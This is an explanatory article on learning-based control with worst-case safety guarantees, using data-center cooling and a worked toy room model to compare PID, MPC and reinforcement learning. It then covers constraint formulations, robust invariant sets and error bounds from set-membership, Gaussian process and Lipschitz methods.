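# Learning-based control with worst-case safety guarantees in physical infrastructure

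## How a cooling plant is controlled and what learning adds

Learning-based control means running a physical system with a controller that is at least partly fitted to data rather than designed entirely by hand. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor, a heated building or a server room with its cooling equipment. A worst-case safety guarantee is a proof that the plant stays within its limits for every disturbance in a stated range. A disturbance is anything that affects the plant but is not chosen by the controller. Control theory can supply such proofs when the engineer knows the plant's equations well. Learning is most appealing when nobody knows those equations well, so it is hard to combine with such proofs. Data-center cooling illustrates this difficulty well because several companies have run learned controllers on live cooling equipment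 and described how they did it.

### The cooling loop

Servers turn the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical arrangement at a large Google facility, where water carries most of the heat. Chillers and evaporative cooling towers cool the water, which then flows to dozens of air handling units on the server floor. A fan in each unit blows air across the cold water. The cooled air enters a "cold aisle" between two rows of server racks, passes through the servers, and comes out warm into the "hot aisle" on the other side. A physical barrier usually separates the two aisles. The hot air returns to the air handlers, and the warmed water returns to the chillers and towers.

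A cooling tower sheds heat by evaporation, which costs little but depends on the outside air. When that air is too warm or humid, a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) has to push the heat out, as Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes another design, in which halls use outside air directly, with a water mist to cool or humidify it, and must stay between 18 and 30 °C. Newer facilities for AI often bring liquid to the servers themselves. In *LC-Opt*, a simulation benchmark for this design, the controls are the cooling-tower settings, the temperature and flow of the liquid, and valves at small groups of servers.

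On the server floor that Lazic and colleagues studied, a controller can adjust the fan speed and water valve opening of each air handler. It has to keep the cold aisle cool enough and maintain a small pressure difference between the aisles so that cold air flows through the servers. It cannot control the disturbances, which are the servers' workload and the temperature of the incoming water.

### A room in one equation

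A toy version of such a room helps to make the ideas exact. Its numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real facility.

Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the simplest useful model of a room's temperature: the room's heat capacity, times the rate at which its temperature changes, equals the sum of all the heat flowing in, with cooling counted as negative. Divide by the heat capacity, look at the room only every five minutes, and cancel the heat that everyone expects against the cooling that exactly balances it. What remains is

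x[k+1] = x[k] − u[k] + w[k]

Here k counts the five-minute steps, and x is the room's temperature in degrees above 24 °C. The limit is x = 3, or 27 °C. The controller chooses u, the cooling beyond what is needed to balance the expected heat, in degrees per step. The equipment can provide values of u from −1 to 1, and a negative u means cooling less than is needed for balance. The disturbance w is the combined effect of everything unexpected, such as a burst of computing, warmer water or an error in the equation, and lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

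For example, a room is at 25.5 °C, so x = 1.5. The controller picks u = 0.4. Over the next five minutes the servers run a little hotter than forecast, so w = 0.1, and the new x is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2, or 25.2 °C. With the worst disturbance, w = 0.3, x would have been 1.4. The controller must choose u before w happens, and much of what follows depends on this order.

### Feedback, set points and hand-written rules

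The ordinary answer to an unknown disturbance is feedback: measure the temperature, compare it with a target, correct, and measure again. The target is the set point. Most industrial feedback uses a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), whose formula Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, write as

u(t) = kp·e(t) + ki·∫e(τ)dτ + kd·de(t)/dt

where e is the error, which for a cooling loop is the measured temperature minus the set point. The three k's are constants that an engineer tunes.

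In the toy room, a proportional term alone can leave the temperature above the set point. The set point here is x = 2, and kp = 0.5. At x = 2.6 the error is 0.6, so the controller sets u = 0.3. If the servers run steadily hotter than forecast, with w = 0.2 at every step, the temperature settles only when u is also 0.2. That requires an error of 0.4, so the temperature stays at x = 2.4 for as long as the extra load lasts. The integral term adds up this leftover error over time and raises the cooling until the error is gone. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, which helps to catch a rise early.

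Most industrial control loops use this formula. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the basic regulating loops used PID. Data centers use it too. On the floor that Lazic and colleagues studied, every air handler had its own hand-tuned PID controller. Each controller regulated the temperature of the air leaving its unit. The cold aisle temperature matters more for the servers, but it responds slowly and depends on several units at once. Independent loops can also leave some units nearly idle while others run at full capacity to compensate, so the operators had added software that used rules of thumb to rebalance them.

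Chiller plants have a similar upper layer, which Luo and colleagues call the Sequence of Operations. It is a program of hand-written rules for when to switch equipment on or off and which set points to give it. The rules might set a target temperature for the chilled water, which a loop inside the chiller then maintains. In Meta's halls, the airflow set point typically comes from a simple calculation based on the server load, the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference.

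PID is cheap and well understood, but it does not forecast. The baseline cooling loop in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) adjusts the supply air only after the returning air has strayed from its set point. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list other weaknesses of PID, including difficulty with slow plants, loops that disturb each other, and equipment whose behavior changes with load or age.

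### What caution costs

People who tune such a system by hand leave plenty of room below the temperature limit, because they will be blamed if servers overheat. Lazic and colleagues call the existing controllers "somewhat conservative", and Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give preventing overheating as the reason. The extra airflow is expensive because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by a tenth saves about 27% of its electricity.

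How much money is at stake depends on the building. Zhan and colleagues, citing a 2014 source, put cooling at 30 to 40% of a typical data center's energy, which now looks high for the best facilities. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives about 7% for efficient "hyperscale" (very large) sites and over 30% for less efficient company data centers. The newest US figures are in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that overhead, meaning everything other than the computing equipment and mostly cooling, took 31% of US data-center electricity in 2024, down from 36% in 2018. The 2024 share is roughly 60 of 192 terawatt-hours. The report estimates only about 0.145 units of overhead for each unit that reaches the computers in AI facilities, against a national average of 0.45. A percentage saved on cooling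 is therefore worth less in a new AI facility than in an old server room, although the new facilities are growing so fast that the total remains large.

### Planning with a model

A controller that uses model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead instead of only reacting. At each step, it reads the sensors and uses a model of the plant to predict how temperatures would change under different sequences of actions. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and applies only the first action. Then it takes new measurements and plans again, which lets it correct for errors in its earlier predictions.

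The model can come from physics or from data, and Lazic and colleagues used data. Their model predicts the next sensor readings as a weighted sum of the last five readings and control settings, taken 30 seconds apart, plus the latest server load and water temperature. To collect data for fitting the weights, they varied the fan and valve settings at random for three hours, within a range that past operation suggested was safe.

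They also tried using old records. A week of logs from the PID controllers held 56 times as much data but was less informative. The controllers had kept the leaving air a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water, so a model fitted to the logs could learn that relationship and little about what the valve does. A plant that runs well in a narrow range produces poor evidence about what happens outside it, which is a problem for every method that learns from records.

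Their planner puts hard limits on fan speeds, valve openings and how quickly either may change, but not on the aisle temperature. Instead, it penalizes deviations from the temperature set point, and it assumes that server load and water temperature will stay at their current values. This is a reasonable way to run a room efficiently, but it doesn't guarantee that the room will stay below a given temperature.

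### Learning a policy

A policy is a rule that maps measurements directly to actions. PID is a very simple policy, while a learned one is often a neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a policy using a reward, a number that scores each action's result. In the system that Luo and colleagues tried on two commercial buildings, the policy received 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, and the reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes. RL seeks the highest total reward over time, so an action scores badly if it saves energy now but increases energy use by a larger amount an hour later.

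Luo and colleagues prefer RL to MPC partly because MPC needs a detailed physical model of each building. That is a fair criticism of traditional MPC, but Lazic and colleagues did not need such a model. In practice the two families overlap. Lazic and colleagues call their own planner an RL agent, and the system in the two buildings used its networks to predict the consequences of about 100,000 candidate actions at each step, which is much like planning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, several of them at Google, describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one used there.

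Textbook RL learns by trial and error, which an operator cannot allow when an error could overheat a few thousand servers. Offline RL avoids this by learning only from recorded data, but the data cover only the actions the old controller took. For any other action, the learned estimate of future reward is a guess, and a method that seeks the highest estimate will tend to choose actions whose estimates are too high. Zhan and colleagues describe how such errors build up during training. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, which can also preserve the old controller's caution.

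A policy can also be trained in a simulator. Meta starts from recorded conditions, tries out actions in a physics-based simulation of the building, and trains the policy on those that earn the best reward. This covers weather and loads that the records lack. Zhan and colleagues call policies trained this way hardly deployable, because simulators of server rooms are hard to build and leave a large gap to reality. Meta's pilot is evidence against the strong form of that claim, since its policy has set the airflow in one data-center region since 2021. But adjusting one airflow set point is easier than controlling the 22 fans and valves in a room like the one Zhan and colleagues describe. Most of the field has not yet tested its controllers outside simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, sorted 28 control studies, mainly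 from their abstracts, and counted 18 tested only in simulation and 5 that reached physical hardware or a working facility.

Learning can be added without replacing the whole controller. A learned component can tune a PID loop, replace it, work with MPC, or choose set points for the existing loops. Luo and colleagues used a learned agent to choose set points. The building's management system checked each recommendation and could change it, and the agent returned control to the old rules when it found no safe action.

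But "safe" in that sentence depends on a prediction. The system discarded every action that its networks predicted would break a limit, such as one on water temperature. Luo and colleagues say the limits hold if the prediction model is correct, and that they found it impossible to guarantee more than that about future measurements. Zhan and colleagues put temperature into the reward, which falls when a cold aisle is near or above its threshold. A policy can learn from this penalty to keep the aisle cool, but the penalty does not guarantee that the aisle will stay below the threshold.

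In the toy room, a small disturbance is enough to break the temperature limit. Suppose an MPC controller aims for x = 3, exactly at the limit, because a warmer room costs less to run, and its model includes no disturbance. At x = 2.6 the best plan is to cool less for one step, u = −0.4, and reach 3.0. If the disturbance is actually 0.3, the room reaches 3.3, or 27.3 °C. The next plan will correct this, but the room has already crossed the limit. An engineer who trusts that the disturbance never exceeds 0.3 can prevent this by leaving a margin, which is the idea behind robust MPC. In a real server room, both the equation and the 0.3 come from data, which raises the question of what can still be guaranteed about the temperature.

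## What a worst-case safety guarantee states

To prove anything about the toy room, an engineer first has to write down four sets. X contains the allowed states, here every x up to 3. U contains the actions that the equipment can deliver, from −1 to 1. W is the disturbance set, from −0.3 to 0.3. S contains the starting states that the promise covers. A controller π turns each measured state into an action, u[k] = π(x[k]). It has a worst-case guarantee if

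for every x[0] in S, and every sequence w[0], w[1], w[2], … of values from W: x[k] is in X and u[k] is in U at every step k.

This statement contains no probabilities. The same controller has to handle every sequence, including one in which w = 0.3 at each step for a whole year, however unlikely that is. As before, w includes model error, as it does in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026).

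### Robust invariant sets

A plant that is within the limit now may be unable to stay there. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already be unable to stay on it.

The same can happen in a server room with slow equipment. Suppose the cooling in the toy room could rise by only 0.3 per step. A room at x = 2.5 with the cooling at u = −1 is within its limit, but the next u can be at most −0.7, so the room reaches 3.2 even with no disturbance. S for such a room must exclude some states that X allows.

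A set of states is robust invariant if some control rule keeps the plant's state in the set forever, from every starting state in the set and whatever disturbances from W occur. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) takes this definition from the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. It also cites his result that a plant can stay within X forever from at least one starting state if, and only if, X contains a robust invariant set.

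Checking a candidate set requires looking only one time step ahead. For each state in the set, there must be an action in U that keeps the next state in the set for every w in W. The same condition then holds at the next state, so the plant can be kept in the set indefinitely.

In the original toy room, where the cooling can change instantly, the set of all x up to 3 passes. At x = 3 the controller applies u = 0.3, which is within the equipment's limit of 1. The next state is 3 − 0.3 + w, which is at most 3 because w is at most 0.3. From any cooler state, u = 0.3 also leads to 3 or less.

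A cooler room needs less than u = 0.3. Any action of at least x − 2.7 is safe, because even the worst disturbance then leaves the room at 3 or below. At x = 2.6, this means u ≥ −0.1, but the MPC controller that broke the limit in the first section chose −0.4. A safe action existed and the controller did not take it, so an invariant set alone does not guarantee that a particular controller is safe.

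Sometimes no safe action exists. If w could reach 1.2, the worst disturbance would heat the room by 0.2 °C per step even at full cooling. A room starting at 24 °C would cross 27 °C in the sixteenth step, after 80 minutes, and a colder start would only delay this. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for how large a disturbance set must be before every possible controller fails in this way. Engineers can use these formulas to size equipment before anyone trains a policy.

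### Stability

Much of control theory is about proving stability, meaning that a plant settles near its target. Schoellig and colleagues define one common version, input-to-state stability, as requiring the distance from the target to stay below the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest disturbance.

The proportional controller from the first section, with kp = 0.5, has this property. At each step it halves the error and then w is added, so while the equipment stays within its range, the error after k steps is at most

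0.5ᵏ × |e[0]| + 0.6

The 0.6 is the sum of 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 and so on, for a worst-case disturbance that continues indefinitely. With the set point at x = 2, the room settles no higher than 2.6. From any start up to 3 it also never crosses the limit, so this ordinary controller has a worst-case guarantee, though it keeps the room cooler. If an operator raises the set point to 2.6 to save energy, the controller is as stable as before, but a steady disturbance of 0.3 now takes the room past the limit to 3.2, or 27.2 °C. Conversely, a room that swings between 20 and 26 °C forever stays within its limit without ever settling.

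*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) counts stability among the safety constraints, so readers have to check which property a theorem about "safety" proves.

### Limits on an average

Reinforcement learning often limits an average instead. The standard framework, a constrained Markov decision process, attaches a safety cost c to each state and action and requires

E[ Σ c(x[k], u[k]) ] ≤ d

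where E is the average over all the runs that chance could produce and d is a budget. This fits RL well because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. But it allows very bad hours. Google's cooling system reads its sensors every five minutes, as Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, and a year has 105,120 such steps. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees above 27 °C, and the budget allows an average of 0.01 degrees per step. A room that is fine all year except for three hours at 37 °C averages 0.0034 and passes easily.

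The average can also hide differences between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which a policy can, at each step, go left for one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and stop. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage only has to average 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, and about 16% of its runs take at least 10 units of damage.

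The share of time that temperatures stay within a range is also an average. *LC-Opt* uses this measure to score its liquid-cooling controllers, and the rule-based baseline keeps temperatures in the ideal range 76.92% of the time. This is a fair way to compare controllers, but it doesn't show how hot the servers got during the other 23% of the time.

### Limits on a probability

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, and its strength depends heavily on the period that the probability refers to. A 99% guarantee that applies to each five-minute step allows about 1,050 violations a year on average, or 88 hours above the limit. Because a hot room takes time to cool, these violations could all occur in a single episode of about three and a half days.

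To expect at most one violation a year, an operator needs a failure chance below about 1 in 100,000 per step. At that rate, if the steps were independent, about 63% of years would have at least one violation. The chance of any violation is at most the expected number of violations (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*), whether or not the steps are independent. An expected 0.01 violations a year, or about 1 failure in 10.5 million steps, is therefore enough for a 99% chance of a year without violations.

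The inequality also shows that a tight enough limit on an average implies a limit on a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection but points out that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent. For instance, limiting the chance of any violation in a year to 1% does not limit how long a violation lasts.

Safety guarantees for short periods can give a useless bound for a long period when their failure probabilities are added. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the guarantee for a driving controller covers the next few steps, and the bound for a longer trip is the sum over successive stretches. For a cooling plant with a 1% chance of failure per hour, the same sum over a year's 8,760 hours is 87.6, which is useless as a bound because no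 probability exceeds 1.

Whether a controller can have zero chance of failure depends on the disturbances. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) explains that no controller can keep the state within fixed bounds with certainty under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, because any value, however large, has some chance of occurring. If w in the toy room were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would exceed 0.3 about 142 times a year. The limits of W are an assumption, and a worst-case guarantee covers only disturbances within them.

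Limits on a probability are an exception. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that the chance of ever breaking a limit can stay small even with unbounded disturbances, if the chance of a first violation falls fast enough over time. The toy room could meet this condition by getting steadily colder forever, but that would be of little use to an operator.

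A probability can also describe the learning instead of the plant. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relies on a bound that contains the true plant with probability at least 1 − δ. A δ of 5% is the maximum chance that the learning procedure produces a wrong bound, not the share of steps that fail. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee is void for the whole life of the controller.

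### Sorting the claims

Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels. A worst-case guarantee belongs at Level III, where the constraints hold at every step. At Level II, they hold with a stated probability. At Level I, a penalty or a limit on the expected amount of violation only encourages the controller to satisfy them. Level II covers a huge range of guarantees because the stated probability can be high or low.

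A controller can be at different levels for different variables. The planner that Lazic and colleagues built is at Level III for fan speeds and valve openings, but only at Level I for cold-aisle temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the same split in the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, where the policy can guarantee limits on its own actions by construction, but not on future sensor readings. The temperature penalty that Zhan and colleagues use is also Level I.

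Google's claims are harder to assign to a level. Gamble and Gao write that their AI satisfies "a robust set of safety constraints" and rejects actions in which it has low confidence. They give no probability that would put this at Level II. One of their eight safety mechanisms switches the plant to a neutral state if the AI violates a constraint. This mechanism would be unnecessary if a Level III guarantee covered everything that matters. It is still a sensible precaution, and arguably more useful than a theorem with doubtful assumptions.

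*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), on RL for data centers, writes its constraint in Level III form, as a limit that must hold at all times, and acknowledges that the usual RL objective does not guarantee it. It proposes replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one and testing policies in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the facility. Whether this reaches Level III depends on how the designers chose the set of "safe" actions. It can if they derived the set robustly, like u ≥ x − 2.7 in the toy room. Testing in a simulator covers only the disturbances that were simulated.

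For home heating and cooling, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) goes further and certifies a trained neural network by showing that a set of temperatures is invariant. This is a Level III argument, but it needs a constant that bounds how sharply the building can respond. That constant comes from recorded data, so the certificate fails if the building can respond more sharply than the records show.

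Vignola and colleagues combine levels in another way. Their algorithm is "safe" throughout learning in the sense that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its budget in every episode. This adds a confidence level to a Level I constraint, which is useful but much weaker than a guarantee that no server will overheat.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found that studies of building control report violations in different forms. One study reports an effect on comfort of less than 0.5 °C, another a deviation of up to 1.2 °C from the set point, and a third the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants. The researchers ask designers to declare the allowed range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee. An operator with a Level III guarantee for the cold aisle would then see the highest recorded temperature rather than a yearly average.

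### What every guarantee assumes

Even a Level III guarantee is conditional. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. Vignola and colleagues note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the unknown plant.

The toy room example depends on six premises. In the table, the controller always uses the least cooling that the proof allows, u = x − 2.7, down to the equipment's minimum of −1.

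| Premise | In the toy room | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the model | One temperature describes the whole room | A rack 1 °C hotter than the rest is at 28 °C when x = 3 |
| Disturbance set | w is never above 0.3 | At x = 3, w = 0.5 takes the room to 3.2 |
| Written constraints | Temperature is the only thing to limit | Humidity can reach any level without breaking the guarantee |
| Sensors | The controller knows x exactly | At x = 3, a sensor that reads 0.2 too low leads to u = 0.1, and the room can reach 3.2 |
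| Actuators | Cooling up to u = 1 is available | If only 0.2 is available, the worst disturbance heats the room by 0.1 per step |
| Computation | A new action is ready at every step | The room goes from 2.6 to 3.0 with u = −0.1; if the next action is late and the old one stays on, it can reach 3.4 |

Careful papers state such premises. Wabersich and colleagues assume that the state is measured directly and continuously. The guarantee in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) does not cover measurement noise, the effects of acting only at intervals, or errors in how strongly the inputs act on the plant, unless they fit the form of model error that the proof allows. In *SAFTER* (2026), which tests a safety filter on a four-legged robot, the theorem applies to a simplified model in continuous time, but the real filter recomputes its answer ten times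 a second, and the theorem does not cover what happens between those updates. The toy room has the same gap, since its equation gives the temperature only every five minutes.

An engineer can bring some of these problems inside the guarantee by adding a margin. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, the controller can add 0.2 to every reading, and the original proof holds again, though the room is kept slightly cooler. A wider W can cover model error in the same way, but the engineer needs to know how large the error can be, and for a model fitted to data, that bound has to come from the data as well. Other failures, such as a missing constraint or a broken chiller, cannot be treated as a small addition to w. For example, no temperature margin will enforce a humidity limit that is missing from the constraints.

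## Bounds on the error of a learned model

An uncertainty bound is a stated limit on how large a learned model's errors can be. To get one from data, control engineers mostly use set-membership estimation, Gaussian process regression, ensembles of neural networks or conformal prediction. Each method needs an assumption that the data cannot confirm, and if that assumption is false, the bound can be too small.

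### Set-membership estimation

So far, one unit of cooling in the toy room has lowered the temperature by exactly one degree. An engineer who does not know this can write

x[k+1] = x[k] − b·u[k] + w[k]

and look for b, the effect of one unit of cooling, in the plant's records. One record shows the room going from x = 2.0 to 1.2 under full cooling, u = 1. The disturbance in that step must have been b − 0.8. If w always lies between −0.3 and 0.3, then b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Another record shows the room warming from 1.0 to 2.2 under u = −1, which puts b between 0.9 and 1.5. Only values from 0.9 to 1.1 fit both.

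For a linear model with many unknown coefficients θ, the method keeps the set

Θ = { θ : x[t+1] − θ·z[t] is in W for every recorded step t }

where z[t] contains the state and the action at step t. The true coefficients always stay in this set if every disturbance was in W, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, point out. That conclusion involves no probabilities, so it can support a worst-case guarantee.

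A smaller set allows a less cautious controller. At x = 3, the controller must choose u = 0.6 to be safe if b is known only to be at least 0.5, but it can choose u = 0.34 if b is known to be at least 0.9. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) uses set-membership estimation to shrink its planner's safety margin in the same way.

Records narrow the set only if the control inputs were large enough. If the room goes from 2.0 to 1.9 under u = 0.1, b could be anything from −2 to 4. Lazic and colleagues had a similar problem with their week of PID logs. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) cites a proof that the set shrinks to the true coefficients if the inputs keep varying enough and the engineer knows a tight limit on the disturbance. Li and colleagues show that, for several common kinds of disturbance, the width of the set falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of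 records, while the error limit from ordinary least squares falls as 1/√T. Making the set ten times narrower then takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times, although the 1/T rate worsens faster than the least-squares rate as the number of variables grows.

The weak point is W, since the bounds on b can be wrong if W is too small. Suppose the engineer believes that w never exceeds 0.1, but it was 0.2 in both records. From the cooling record, the engineer would now infer that b is between 0.7 and 0.9, and from the warming record that it is between 1.1 and 1.3. No value fits both, so the engineer can tell that something is wrong. With only warming records, the engineer would not see this contradiction, would overestimate the cooling, and would choose u = 0.1 at x = 3. A disturbance of 0.2 would then take the room to 3.1.

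Li and colleagues argue that disturbances in buildings are bounded because they come from outside heat. This is reasonable, but it does not give the engineer a numerical bound. They acknowledge that a tight bound can be hard to know and offer a variant that learns a cautious one from data, under further assumptions about how the disturbances vary. The method also needs an equation of known form, which real equipment often lacks.

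### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process (GP) regression fits a function f without fixing its formula in advance. Let f(z) be the heat that a room gains when the outdoor temperature is z. The engineer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which expresses how closely the values of f at two inputs should be related. A popular choice is

k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. From the measurements, the method computes an estimate, mean(z), and a standard deviation, σ(z), for every z. With ℓ = 5 °C and one exact measurement at 20 °C, σ is 0.20 at 21 °C and 0.99 at 30 °C.

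Once the kernel is fixed, σ depends on where the engineer measured and not on what the measurements were. A surprising reading changes the mean and leaves σ as it was. To turn σ into a bound, the engineer has to multiply it by a factor β that allows for how irregular f might be. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, give a widely used version, which Chowdhury and Gopalan derived in 2017. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every z in the range of interest,

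|f(z) − mean(z)| ≤ β·σ(z), with β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. It counts as failing if f leaves the band at even one z. The chance comes from the noise in the measurements, since f itself is fixed.
- R limits the noise. Large measurement errors must be no more likely, in a precise sense, than under a bell curve with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that never exceeds R also qualifies.
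- γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the given number of measurements could reveal about f if the engineer placed them as well as possible. It depends on the kernel and the number of measurements.
- B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a number that measures how irregular f is relative to the kernel.

The full name of this norm is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm. If f is a sum of kernel bumps, with weight aᵢ on the bump centered at zᵢ, then its norm is

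‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) )

With the kernel above, a function that equals 1 at both 20 °C and 21 °C can have a norm of about 1, but one that equals 1 at 20 °C and −1 at 21 °C has a norm of at least 10, because such a large change over 1 °C requires large weights of opposite sign. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the norm as a measure of complexity that increases when a function varies rapidly.

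B often contributes more to β than the rest of the formula does. With R = 0.1, γ = 5, δ = 0.01 and B = 10, β is 10.46. Cutting δ, the allowed probability that the bound fails, to 0.0001 raises β only to 10.55, whereas doubling B raises it to 20.46. The engineer must know B for the bound to mean anything. Measurements alone cannot determine it, because f could have a narrow spike between two of them that changes none of the readings but makes the norm arbitrarily large.

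### Where B could come from

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how this kind of bound is used in practice in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying one setting at a time. SafeOpt is meant to try only settings whose performance is above a safety threshold according to the GP bound. As far as they could find, every earlier implementation had replaced the formula for β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee.

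To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β fixed at 2, the true function left the band somewhere for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with different values of B and a promised failure rate of at most 1%. The table shows the results. Final performance is the distance from the safety threshold to the setting that the algorithm judged best, as a share of the distance to the true optimum.

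| Rule | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too small | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too large | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Slope limit instead of B | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The guaranteed limit of 1% applies to each function separately. In the row for B = 2.5, the average over the hundred functions is 0.86%, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial. An operator with one plant cannot rely on the average.

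Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work well either. With B at twice the true value, the band was so wide that no new setting could be certified in about two-thirds of the runs. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what a "very conservative" B would be. An engineer can judge whether 40 °C is a cautious assumption for a hot day, but has no similar intuition for whether a norm of 10 or 1,000 is cautious for a chiller.

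The norm has many equivalent descriptions. For some kernels it is a kind of energy that penalizes high frequencies, and for others it is a limit of quantities computed at more and more points. Fiedler and colleagues find that, except in trivial cases, none of these descriptions turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. Several give only lower bounds on the norm, whereas B must be an upper bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) gives a shorter version of the argument for control engineers and concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot at present be made reliably safe in practice while their safety depends on B.

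Other papers largely accept the diagnosis. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) says that finding a reliable limit on the norm that is not overly cautious is an open problem. It mentions the common workaround of multiplying the fitted function's norm by a safety factor. The fitted norm is never larger than the true one, but the data do not show how large the factor must be. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes that B is known. Reed and colleagues are more optimistic and write that earlier techniques can bound B conservatively, though a conservative B also stopped most of the runs in the table.

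The best defense of a hand-picked β is that it often works. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, say that a careful, typically heuristic choice gives bounds that are very useful in practice. Fiedler and colleagues do not dispute the reported successes, but they object to hand-picking β for plants where no failure is acceptable, because nobody can tune it there by watching for failures.

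### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on a quantity that engineers already use, the steepest rate at which an output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L·|z − z′|

for every pair of inputs. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), also assumes that measurement errors never exceed E. After it measures y at setting z, it may try a new setting z′ if

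y − E − L·|z − z′| ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable performance. The proof is short. The true value at z is at least y − E, and moving to z′ can lower it by at most L·|z − z′|.

For a temperature limit, the signs are reversed. Suppose that raising the supply-air set point by 1 °C warms the hottest aisle by at most 1.5 °C, that the sensor is accurate to within 0.2 °C, and that the server load stays steady. The sensor reads 25.0 °C with the set point at 20 °C. At 21 °C the aisle can reach at most 25.0 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 26.7 °C, so the operator may try it. A set point of 21.5 °C could lead to 27.45 °C, which is above the limit, so the operator can't try it yet. If the sensor then reads 25.9 °C at 21 °C, the operator can safely use any set point up to 21.6 °C.

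This holds with certainty, not just with high probability, provided L and E are correct. LoSBO still uses a GP to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor β can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. In the experiments, LoSBO performed slightly better than SafeOpt with the correct B, although Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores well.

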